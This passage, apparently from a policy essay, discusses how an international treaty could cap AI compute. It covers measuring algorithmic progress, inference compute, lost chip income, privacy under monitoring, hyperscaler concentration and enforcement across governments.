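Past algorithmic improvements don't offer a reliable rate to put in a treaty. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* credits mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of a model at a time, with a one-off gain of two or three times. Another gain came in 2022, when researchers corrected an earlier mistake about how to balance a model's size against its training data. A treaty could more sensibly require the parties to measure each year how much computation they need to match an agreed reference model, and to adjust the ceiling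 accordingly.

As with effective compute, the reviewers would need to see companies' best algorithms. The preferred version of Plan A would require developers to publish their training code and algorithms. That would make measurement easier, but the co-author who defends the plan estimates that secret projects could then use about 38 percent of all AI progress.

A ceiling might also slow the improvement of algorithms. The mistake that researchers corrected in 2022 had lasted for years, perhaps partly because finding it took many very large training runs. With less compute, researchers would probably make fewer such discoveries. They would still come up with ideas that can be tested on a few chips, however, and nobody has shown how much algorithmic progress depends on large experiments.

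A total ceiling handles one technical change better than a limit on training runs does, because it also covers the computation a model uses to answer. The *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* warns that developers can improve a model's results by letting it use more computation each time it answers. That could undermine rules based only on training compute.

### Chips that earn money

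Governments that cut their missile forces no longer had to maintain the missiles, whereas companies would lose income under a cap on chips. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, a developer that has to go from 200,000 chips to 80,000 gives up 120,000 chips that could earn about $2.1 billion a year. Its customers also lose whatever they were using those chips for.

This makes a ceiling much more expensive and may make it politically impossible, but it doesn't make chips harder to count. Civilian nuclear power is a closer precedent here than the missile treaties. Almost every country has agreed to declare where its nuclear energy facilities are, and international inspectors regularly check nuclear material that companies use to generate electricity.

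Freedom to mix would reduce the economic damage. A company with a fixed total could keep its most valuable services and drop the least valuable ones, without asking a regulator to judge each one. If governments exempted commercial work from the ceiling to avoid the damage altogether, they would have to check which chips were really doing commercial work.

Those checks could also affect the public in a way that missile inspections never did. According to *Is it Actually a Deal?*, Plan A would make nearly all AI use physically accessible to government monitoring. No more than 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, less than 1 percent of the stock in January 2026, could serve consumers without keeping their data. Another group of up to 100 million H100-equivalents would offer only a probabilistic guarantee of privacy. The author who replied to the critique said that Plan A would still work with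 much more private use. Inspectors who only counted chips would not need to see anyone's conversations.

### Two governments and many companies

The American and Soviet governments controlled every weapon they declared, whereas most AI chips belong to a small number of companies. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. All five are American, so the United States could bring most of the world's compute under a national ceiling by regulating these five companies.

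An agreement would therefore need a second layer of rules. Each government would accept a national total and divide it among its companies, for example by auctioning permits. The other country would care mainly about the total. Similarly, the Soviet Union had no say in how the American Navy and Air Force divided the American share of warheads.

The second layer could be slow to build. Friedman points out that an American president can't simply order companies to reorganise their data centres. Congress controls legislation and spending, courts protect property rights, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. The Chinese government can direct companies more easily but is less used to independent audits. These differences make equal enforcement harder and are one reason Dodge and Hochberg expect a treaty to bind only the United States.

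Other countries also have more influence over chips than they had over American and Soviet missiles. Taiwan makes most advanced chips, and companies in the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea supply essential equipment or parts. If these countries took part, they could report every shipment, which would make both national totals easier to check. Friedman expects them to ask for something in return, such as security guarantees or access to the technology.
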